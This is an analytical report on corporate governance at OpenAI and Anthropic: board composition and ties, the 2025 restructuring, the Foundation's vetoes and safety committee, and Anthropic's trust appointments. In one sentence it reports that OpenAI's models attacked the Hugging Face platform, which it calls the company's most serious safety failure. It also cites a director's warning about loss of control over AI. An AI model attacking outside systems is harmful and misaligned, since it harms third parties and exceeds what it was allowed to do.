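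Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They concluded that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Two days later, Toner said on The TED AI Show, a podcast, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he had misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

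Taylor replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues, and he cited WilmerHale's findings. In The Economist, he and Summers also rejected the former directors' claims and noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

Parts of Toner's account have independent support. Altman did legally own the fund, and a filing in spring 2024 showed that OpenAI had transferred control of it to someone else. Sutskever also testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. But he conceded that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked all of it firsthand.

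The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. WilmerHale's finding rules out an objection to a particular product or to the speed of research as the reason for the dismissal. It leaves open the possibility that the directors had stopped believing what the chief executive told them, in which case they couldn't oversee safety either. It also matters that the investigation reported to two people who owed their seats to the settlement, and that outsiders have only a summary. However, there is strong evidence that the old board handled the dismissal poorly, and its members have not really disputed the outcome.

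### Every change since the settlement

| Date | Change | Background | Stated reason or circumstances | Directors afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join; D'Angelo stays | Technology executive; economist and former Treasury secretary | Settlement of the crisis | 3 |
| 29 November 2023 | Microsoft gains a non-voting observer | OpenAI's largest investor | Closer contact after the surprise of the dismissal | 3 |
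| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Altman returns | Former head of the Gates Foundation; former general counsel of Sony; chief executive of Instacart | Experience to oversee OpenAI's growth; confidence in Altman after the review | 7 |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Expertise in cybersecurity | 8 |
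| July 2024 | Microsoft gives up its observer seat | | Confidence in the new board | 8 |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Expertise in AI safety and robustness | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock | Experience in finance and infrastructure | 10 |
| During 2025 | Simo leaves | | Became an OpenAI executive | 9 |
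| 19 November 2025 | Summers resigns | | Publication of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | 8 |
| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Heads of Nubank and BNY | Experience of technological change and disciplined governance | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board only | AI alignment researcher and government adviser | Technical judgement on safety | 11 |

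No later change was on the public record by early December 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, also counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board.

Microsoft's observer could attend meetings and read papers but not vote, so the seat was never a control right. It gave Microsoft information it had lacked in November 2023. Microsoft expressed confidence in the new board when it gave up the seat. Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining its partnership with OpenAI at the time, and withdrawing removed one sign of influence while losing Microsoft little. An analyst should record Microsoft's gain in access in 2023 and its loss in 2024, but both are weak evidence of how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft, because that dependence rested on money and computing power.

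Altman returned to the board in March 2024, which reversed one term of the settlement after less than four months. He had lost his seat while the investigation was open and regained it on the day OpenAI published the summary, but Brockman did not regain his.

The OpenAI Foundation had nine directors when its new structure took effect on 28 October 2025, and eight after Summers resigned three weeks later. Altman therefore went from holding one of nine votes to one of eight. OpenAI's page about the structure lists only the eight remaining directors, as did The Information at the end of 2025. Both rosters date from after Summers left, so using either one for 28 October would leave him out, a small but consequential error.

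The OpenAI Foundation cited the business records and commitment to philanthropy of Vélez and Vince, both bankers, while Dina read their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Vince was to chair the board's audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. If that is right, it gives some indication of the standard of independence that OpenAI has declined to publish. Its agreements with the attorneys general allow only independent directors on that committee, so the board must have decided that running a bank that buys OpenAI's products does not compromise Vince's independence. OpenAI announced both appointments on the day it disclosed its most serious safety failure, its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There is no evidence that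 the two events were connected.

### Counting the seats at four dates

The shares below are for the nonprofit's board, since OpenAI Group had no board before October 2025. They cover the last settled board before the crisis and the boards at the end of 2024, on the day of the restructuring, and in early December 2026.

A director who works outside OpenAI counts as having a business tie if he or she runs a company that trades with OpenAI, competes with it or invests heavily in AI infrastructure. The rule is mechanical so that two people who apply it should get the same answer. It treats every such tie as material, which favors the critics when the company is a large bank.

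| | 16 November 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 2 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Employees | 3 (50%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (9%) |
| Outsiders with business ties | 1 (17%) | 3 (33%) | 3 (33%) | 5 (45%) |
| Dual directors | No second board | No second board | 8 (89%) | 9 (82%) |

The employees' share of board seats fell during the crisis and has barely changed since. Altman has been the only employee on the board since March 2024, and the share fell from 11% to 9% only because the board grew. His position is surely more secure now than when he sat on the board with two colleagues, one of whom voted to dismiss him. The employees' share alone suggests that management has much less influence than before the crisis, but it does not reflect that employees sometimes vote against each other or that the one who remains is the chief executive.

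The share of board members with business ties has risen in two steps. In 2023, only D'Angelo had one. Taylor, through Sierra, and Simo, whose grocery service Instacart used OpenAI's models, brought the number to three. By October 2025, Ogunlesi had replaced Simo in the count. He is included because his firm buys data centres and other infrastructure that the AI industry needs. Vélez and Vince then brought the number to five.

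The last figure, 45%, excludes Kolter and Altman, and including either one would raise it to 55%. Kolter is excluded because he co-founded but does not run Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models for developers. Altman is excluded because he is already counted in the row above, although *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Counting Altman probably explains why Not For Private Gain found in early September that most directors had entanglements with OpenAI's business. The board then had ten members, so the five outsiders were exactly half, and adding Altman made a majority.

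The change is larger on the company's own board, because Kolter and Christiano have no vote there. Outsiders with ties held three of the eight seats in October 2025 and five of the nine in December 2026, a rise from 38% to 56%. Only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman neither worked at OpenAI nor had a tie under this rule.

D'Angelo competes with OpenAI through Quora, but he also gains from some kinds of success at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court documents that list him as a shareholder of Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

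### The second Foundation-only seat

The share of dual directors has changed least. OpenAI gave the two boards nearly the same members "to avoid fragmented governance". But dual directors who supervise the company for the Foundation have to judge decisions they helped make.

The agreements with the attorneys general therefore require that, within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) serve only on the Foundation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October 2025, and the restructuring closed the next day, so the deadline was late October 2026. Kolter, who chairs the SSC, did not count towards the requirement, and neither did Vélez or Vince, who joined both boards.

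Christiano's appointment on 9 September met the requirement about seven weeks early. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC, and a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He is not a dual director, because as an observer he can attend the company's meetings but not vote. OpenAI had described the second seat in those terms from the start. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects a public relations motive, but accepts that it satisfied the rule.

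OpenAI had promised to fill the seat by having an existing Foundation director "transition" off the company's board. If one of the nine dual directors had done so in September, eight of the Foundation's ten directors (80%) would have remained on both boards. OpenAI instead added a new person to the Foundation's board, which left nine of eleven (82%) on both. The difference is slight and the requirement allows either method, but adding a person let the company keep all its existing directors.

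The effect on votes is also modest. A majority is six votes with either ten directors or eleven. In a dispute with the company, Kolter would have needed five dual directors to support him before, and he and Christiano together now need four. The two can also second each other's motions and compare what they have heard, which Kolter could not do with anyone before and which may matter more than the extra vote.

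Christiano is more independent than the minimum required. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining, and asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour they could verify.

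He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, which raises a different concern. He has promised to recuse himself there from model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. A TechCrunch report in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) expresses doubt that this will calm worries about the industry's influence on policy. Those worries are reasonable, but they concern the government's independence from OpenAI more than the Foundation's independence from the company.

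The Foundation apparently still had no chief executive in December 2026. OpenAI announced in March that the board was looking for an executive director, and Not For Private Gain found the chief executive post unfilled in early September. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), an abridged New York Times report from December, mentions new staff but not a new chief executive. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but no announcement contradicts it.

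The agreements set no deadline for hiring a chief executive, so the vacancy does not breach them, but it leaves the Foundation more dependent on the people it supervises. In March the Foundation hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it also recruited an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, and a former OpenAI vice president, Anna Makanju, to lead programmes. None of these jobs is to check the company's decisions for the board. A chief executive who answered only to the Foundation could do that full time, while its directors are part-time and most have a second set of duties.

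### Lost commitment or needed repair

Many critics think the board lost the directors most willing to put the mission first. Toner had made her career in AI policy, and McCauley advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Both lost their seats after using the nonprofit's power against the chief executive. The board then had no AI safety specialist from the end of November 2023 until Kolter joined the following August. The outsiders who joined were increasingly people whose companies deal with AI firms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman.

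Defenders of the new board can argue that the old one worked badly. It had three outsiders and left three seats empty for months. It dismissed the chief executive of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without preparing the staff, the investors or a lasting successor, and reversed itself within five days. Directors cannot protect a mission, however much they care about it, if their decisions do not hold. On this view, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Nakasone brought the experience of large institutions that the board had lacked, and Kolter and Christiano later brought technical knowledge.

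The case for repair explains the board's growth and most of the 2024 appointments, but it explains later appointments less convincingly. A recently retired bank chief would know as much about audits and listings as a serving one, without running a company that is an OpenAI customer. The case for repair also fails to explain why a board free to choose anyone took eight months to add its first safety expert. Kolter's appointment and the founding of the SSC in spring 2024 show that the new directors saw this gap, but they filled others first.

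The critics' account makes it hard to explain why D'Angelo stayed on the board. He voted to dismiss Altman, helped negotiate the settlement, and is the only person who has served continuously since before the crisis. If the purpose had been to purge everyone who opposed Altman, he should have been among the first to go. Christiano's selection is also hard to explain, since a board that wanted only compliant members would be unlikely to pick someone who publicly doubts that the company is managing its risks well enough.

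Much of the disagreement is about what it means for directors to be bound to a mission. Legally, all the nonprofit's directors owe it the same duty, so replacing one with another does not shift control away from the mission holder. But Toner and McCauley had shown that they would act on that duty even when doing so would seriously harm the company, and their successors have not publicly faced a comparable choice. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested are the closest thing to a test so far, and he testified that they met no resistance.

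The record is consistent with a real loss of commitment in 2023, followed by a slow and partial recovery. The second safety specialist joined the board almost three years after the crisis, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety failures, and filled a seat that the attorneys general had required the company to create.

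## Compare control rights before and after a restructuring: OpenAI's conversion of 2025

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring kept its nonprofit as a nonprofit but converted its business arm from a limited liability company (LLC) that capped investors' returns into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit's powers had depended on the LLC's operating agreement and ended with it. OpenAI, its investors and two attorneys general then had to settle what would replace those powers.

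### Why OpenAI wanted to convert

Under the old structure, investors bought a capped share of future profits but had no say in how the company was run. During the board crisis, Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI's venture investors held "no actual control". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*), but it had no vote on the board either.

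Later investors made their funding conditional on a restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company converted to a structure with uncapped shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Press reports at the time said OpenAI had two years to convert. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but warned in its announcement that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A few days before the restructuring closed, SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion, conditional on the closing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The whole investment, which Mint puts at $41 billion, was complete two months later.

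These conditions explain why OpenAI dropped the profit cap. They explain less well why its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, because SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit had kept control. Investors may well have preferred a company with no nonprofit above it, but they did not insist on it.

OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping the cap on investors' returns. It had designed the cap for a world in which one company might dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. With many strong competitors, it argued, a normal share structure made more sense. That is a reasonable argument about returns, but it is irrelevant to who should appoint the directors.

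### How the plan changed

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The new company would run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports in January valued the nonprofit's shares at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts this at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations one uses. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder.

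Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI in 2024 over its turn towards profit, asked a court to block the plan. In February 2025 he also challenged it by offering, with other investors, $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer was more than three times the reported value of the nonprofit's shares, which made a $30 billion settlement hard to defend as fair. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile bid. OpenAI later presented such rights as protection for the mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after the deal had closed, Musk asked the court to unwind the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

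Civil society groups wanted the nonprofit to keep control, whatever price it was offered. In April 2025 a group of former employees, legal scholars and nonprofits signed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that end. If so, the nonprofit could not simply sell its control and spend the money on other good causes, because it existed to provide control over AGI. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also pressed California's attorney general to intervene.

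The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to go to court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology. Rob Bonta of California, whose office supervises charitable assets held in the state, negotiated alongside her.

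On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed that a future nonprofit board could in theory still dismiss the company's leaders, as the old board did in November 2023.

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued to the attorneys general that this kind of control might achieve little. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against stockholders' money, whoever elects them. If that duty led a director to choose profit, the nonprofit could replace the director, but the successor would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked both that the company's charter put the mission first in every decision and that the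 nonprofit be able to dismiss directors and executives.

The final terms partly met each request. They put the mission first only on safety and security, and let the nonprofit remove directors but gave it no direct power over executives. In September OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and by the closing it was worth about $130 billion. California signed its memorandum on 27 October. Delaware approved OpenAI Group's 30-page charter at 8:07 the next morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

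### Class N stock and the Foundation's vetoes

The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N common stock. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board "sole power and authority" to make these appointments for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. There is probably only one Class N share, since the charter authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, one more than a round number.

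The Foundation's right to appoint the board is separate from its 26% stake. Campaigners Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. Almost any new funding round would reduce the Foundation's percentage, but that alone would not remove its right to appoint the board.

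Class N stock also carries vetoes. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the charter article that states its mission
- sell material assets, or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in start-up charters usually means a merger or sale that passes control to new owners
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
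- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately

The Foundation's veto over changes to the mission article matters most for preventing drift. Delaware law lets an ordinary PBC drop its public benefit by a majority stockholder vote, but OpenAI Group's stockholders would also need the Foundation's consent. The Foundation has no veto over charter amendments outside the list, but its appointees to the board offer some protection because the board must propose any amendment before stockholders can vote on it.

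The exception for Class B shares is puzzling because it implies that these shares can carry some vote on directors, even though the Foundation alone appoints directors. The exception may refer to votes to remove directors, or to what would happen if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to surrender the stock, which would end the Foundation's power of appointment and all these vetoes. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Surrendering the stock is not on this list, though it would presumably count as a change of control.

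California's attorney general would have to sue to stop any of these changes. But the 21-day notice period is long enough to seek an emergency court order, and it does not start until the notice contains all the material facts. The state can also hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's terms are largely the same, so OpenAI would have to satisfy two regulators.

### Who else can remove a director

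Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them with the other stockholders. Not For Private Gain reports that Article V of the charter allows stockholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In its public account of the structure, OpenAI says that the Foundation can replace directors at any time but does not mention that stockholders can remove them.

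Stockholders would struggle to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share has one vote, the Foundation's 26% leaves 74% for everyone else, and about nine in ten of those votes would have to go against the director to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft's 27% would be essential, because the other stockholders hold only 47%. Reaching two-thirds would become easier if new share issues diluted the Foundation or if it sold its shares. The Foundation's economic stake therefore gives its appointees some protection, although its right to appoint them does not depend on that stake.

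Under the annual limit, stockholders could remove two of the eight directors who took office in October 2025, and three of the nine who served in December 2026. The Foundation would choose each replacement, and the memorandum does not stop it from choosing the same person again, so stockholders cannot install a board of their own. They can still remove a director who they think cares too much about the mission, and a director who knows this may be more cautious. They had no power to remove directors under the old structure.

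Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a post on the trade blog Shopifreaks, relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk at the trial of his lawsuit. By this account, a dismissal now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The source is minor and Schizer was one side's expert, but he based the claim on court documents.

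The higher threshold at first made less difference than it appears to. OpenAI Group began with seven non-employee directors, so a dismissal took five votes, the same number as a majority of the nonprofit's nine-member board. However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), could no longer cast one of them. By December 2026 there were eight non-employee directors and a dismissal took six votes. The new rule would have made it easier for the November 2023 board to dismiss Altman, because all three non-employee directors wanted him gone and would not have needed Ilya Sutskever's vote. A majority of the Foundation's board could also replace company directors who refused to act. So the rule protects a chief executive mainly when the non-employee directors disagree and the Foundation is unwilling to intervene.

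### One duty for safety, another for everything else

Before the conversion, the LLC's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in all of the company's decisions. Now OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, and the California Attorney General's memorandum expressly forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on these issues. On everything else, they have the ordinary public benefit corporation duty to balance the mission against those interests.

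The safety rule is much stricter than Delaware's default. A director who voted to release a risky model because a rival was about to launch would have to explain how the release served the mission, and could not cite the revenue lost by waiting. But the rule does not affect decisions that nobody treats as safety matters. Not For Private Gain cites lobbying as one area where commercial interests could conflict with the mission and the stricter rule does not clearly apply.

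The wording of the mission matters more under such a rule. In an article in Mint, a scholar of nonprofit accountability found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The agreements bind both organisations to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot amend, so the deletion did not change the mission itself, although some readers thought it had. The Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The deletion is still a fair clue to how OpenAI wanted to present itself.

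The SSC is a Foundation committee that exercises the Foundation's veto over safety decisions. It can demand that the company reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because managers help write those thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all board and committee meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. The other members may sit on both boards.

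The Foundation can also use the company's staff, research and models without paying for them. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This power could be useful to a committee of part-time directors who want engineers to test a model.

The attorneys general also won promises about procedure, separate from those about safety. Besides an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board, they required that only independent directors sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the first report was due soon.

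### Who owns the company

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All now own the same type of ordinary stock. OpenAI could not have converted without an agreement on how many shares Microsoft's claim to profits was worth, and The Decoder describes the provisional September 2025 deal as essential to the new structure.

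Microsoft's main gains were commercial. According to the companies' joint announcement, it kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It did not gain a right to appoint directors. Its 27% of the shares gives it a large say in any vote to remove a director, but it would need many other shareholders to vote with it.

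The nonprofit lost its authority over AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it. The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended Microsoft's access to later technology. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such claim. The old power was the only one that let the nonprofit keep the most advanced systems entirely out of commercial hands, though a board with commercial partners might never have dared to use it.

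The end of the profit cap is harder to judge. The nonprofit had owned about 2% of the business, according to reports from 2023, and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Suppose those caps totaled *T* and the business eventually paid out *X*. If *X* exceeded *T*, the nonprofit would have received *X* − *T* under the old terms, compared with 0.26*X* under the new ones. The old terms pay more once *X* exceeds about 1.35*T*. This calculation leaves out the nonprofit's old 2%, any later dilution, and the warrant described below. Even so, it shows that the nonprofit gave up most of the money from an extraordinary success in return for a large share of an ordinary one. Outsiders can't calculate the threshold between the two because OpenAI has not published the latest caps.

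The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with over half the company, as Transformer reported, and OpenAI cited the warrant in its defence. The Foundation's tax filing later showed that it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those rights are the warrant and the equity was still 26% of the company, the two together made up about 31% of its value, well short of half, though Mowshowitz's figure rests on his own view of what the nonprofit's claims were worth.

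Not For Private Gain seems to overstate the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, even when the SSC is deciding whether to release a model. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so delaying one release by a few months should hardly affect it, and a disaster could wipe it out. The old right to profits above the cap also rewarded the nonprofit for spectacular growth. The ordinary 26% stake is the bigger change, because the Foundation now gains or loses with the other stockholders every time the share price moves.

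### What critics doubt and how OpenAI answers

Critics' most serious doubt is about the overlapping boards. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board means almost nothing. That power would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The nonprofit has no owners who could replace the directors either, because its founding certificate, included in the registration papers of OpenAI (2017), made it a corporation without stock.

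OpenAI's defence that the overlap between the boards keeps governance from fragmenting has some merit. A separate board might know too little about the company to supervise it, or might block decisions it did not understand. But the Foundation needs its powers most when it disagrees with the company, and the same people are unlikely to overrule themselves. The attorneys general required yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, covering their separate duties. This is a modest safeguard, because the trainers are outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

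The scope of "safety and security" is also uncertain. Bracy objects that the charter never defines the phrase. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it includes all actions and decisions of SSC members in that role. This definition is circular, which could help the committee argue that any matter it takes up is a safety matter. Its right to approve company actions is narrower, because it must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If the committee used to review only the release of new models, the company could argue that the committee has no say over, for example, how models are trained or whether to cut the safety staff.

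The board resolution and the contract that define the committee's powers could settle this, but neither has been published. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California's attorney general the contract and any material amendment, so at least one regulator should be able to tell when the company breaks the contract, though the public and investors cannot. Secrecy is therefore a serious problem for outside judgement but a smaller one for enforcement, as long as the attorney general stays interested. In 2026 his office confirmed to Bracy's coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, but did not say what the investigation was about.

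OpenAI claims that its structure preserves "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The claim is defensible on formal rights, because the Foundation appoints the whole board and can halt a release, while Anthropic's trust elects only some of the directors and has no veto. The claim is weak on the separation between supervisors and supervised, because Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI can also cite the Foundation's resources. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot, and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. That money does not make the Foundation any better at controlling the company, though it can do a great deal of good.

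### Kept, narrowed, lost and gained

The last column of this table is a judgement from the mission holder's point of view. The LLC's operating agreement was never fully public, so some entries in the second column rely on descriptions of it by OpenAI and its critics.

| Power or right | Before the conversion | From 28 October 2025 | Result for the nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directing the business | The nonprofit's board managed it through a company it owned | The Foundation alone appoints the directors who manage it | Narrowed |
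| Removing directors | Investors had no vote | The Foundation at any time; stockholders by a two-thirds vote, within a yearly limit | Narrowed |
| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's board | Reportedly two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors | Narrowed |
| Amending the rules | Part of the nonprofit's general control | A veto over listed changes, including to the mission | Narrowed |
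| Approving a sale | Part of the nonprofit's general control | The Foundation's written approval | Kept |
| Stopping a release | Part of the nonprofit's general control | The SSC can halt any release | Kept |
| Duty to the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced with profit elsewhere | Narrowed |
| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | Lost |
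| Profits above the cap | All to the nonprofit | No cap | Lost |
| Ownership | About 2%, by report | 26% and a warrant | Gained |
| Attorneys general | General supervision of a charity | The same, plus specific terms, notice and regular meetings | Gained |

The rows differ too much in importance for a simple count to settle the comparison. The nonprofit kept the two powers it would need in an emergency, and the attorneys general deserve much of the credit for that. The gains are mostly in money and outside supervision. The most important loss is in the first row. When the nonprofit managed the business, it could overrule any decision, including those on pricing, hiring and partnerships. The Foundation must now either justify its objection on safety and security grounds or replace directors until the board agrees.

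The conversion was a limited case of governance drift as defined here. Investors gained uncapped returns and a weak power to remove directors. Most of the authority the nonprofit gave up went to OpenAI Group's board, which on the first day consisted entirely of the nonprofit's own directors. The same eight people therefore remained in charge, but in most decisions they could now weigh stockholders' financial interests against the mission.

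## Follow a trust's appointments: Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

The OpenAI Foundation could appoint every director of OpenAI Group from the company's first day. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gained the right to fill board seats in stages and often left them empty. To measure the trust's control, an outsider needs to know how many seats it could fill on each date and how many it had filled. According to press reports, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in November 2024. By October 2026, however, its directors had made up a majority for only 38 days.

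### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows. It serves a goal instead of beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce its terms. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trust exists to balance the influence of these same people. Their right to enforce it is probably only a small weakness, because a lawsuit would presumably have to show that the trustees had broken the trust's terms, and electing a cautious director would not break them.

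The trust's goal is broader than safety. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects, which is almost the same balance the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. A trustee who elects an experienced business executive is acting within that purpose. Critics who think the trust should put safety above everything else expect more than its terms require.

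The trust has five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as a trustee, but it only does the administrative work that keeps the trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. In practice they can serve several terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, has been a trustee since 2023. The voting trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the cost would clearly exceed the benefit to the trust.

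According to the S-1 Anthropic filed in October 2026, the Class T stock that elects the trust's directors carries no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters.

The number of Class T seats rose with time and with the money Anthropic raised. Anthropic said it started small because it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and because a young company often works best with simple governance and few stakeholders. It expected checks and balances to matter more as the company matured and its effects on society grew. This approach also benefited the founders, who faced fewer constraints in the early years. By the same reasoning, the trust should fill its seats promptly once it gains them.

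### The promised schedule

Anthropic publicly promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, but its announcement gave no dates or dollar amounts for the intermediate steps. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record on LessWrong in 2026, puts the deadline at September 2027.

According to a 2024 press article, quoted by a commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust elected one of the board's five members at the time, and the number would rise to two that July and three that November. November 2024 was almost three years ahead of the deadline, presumably because Anthropic had reached its fundraising milestones.

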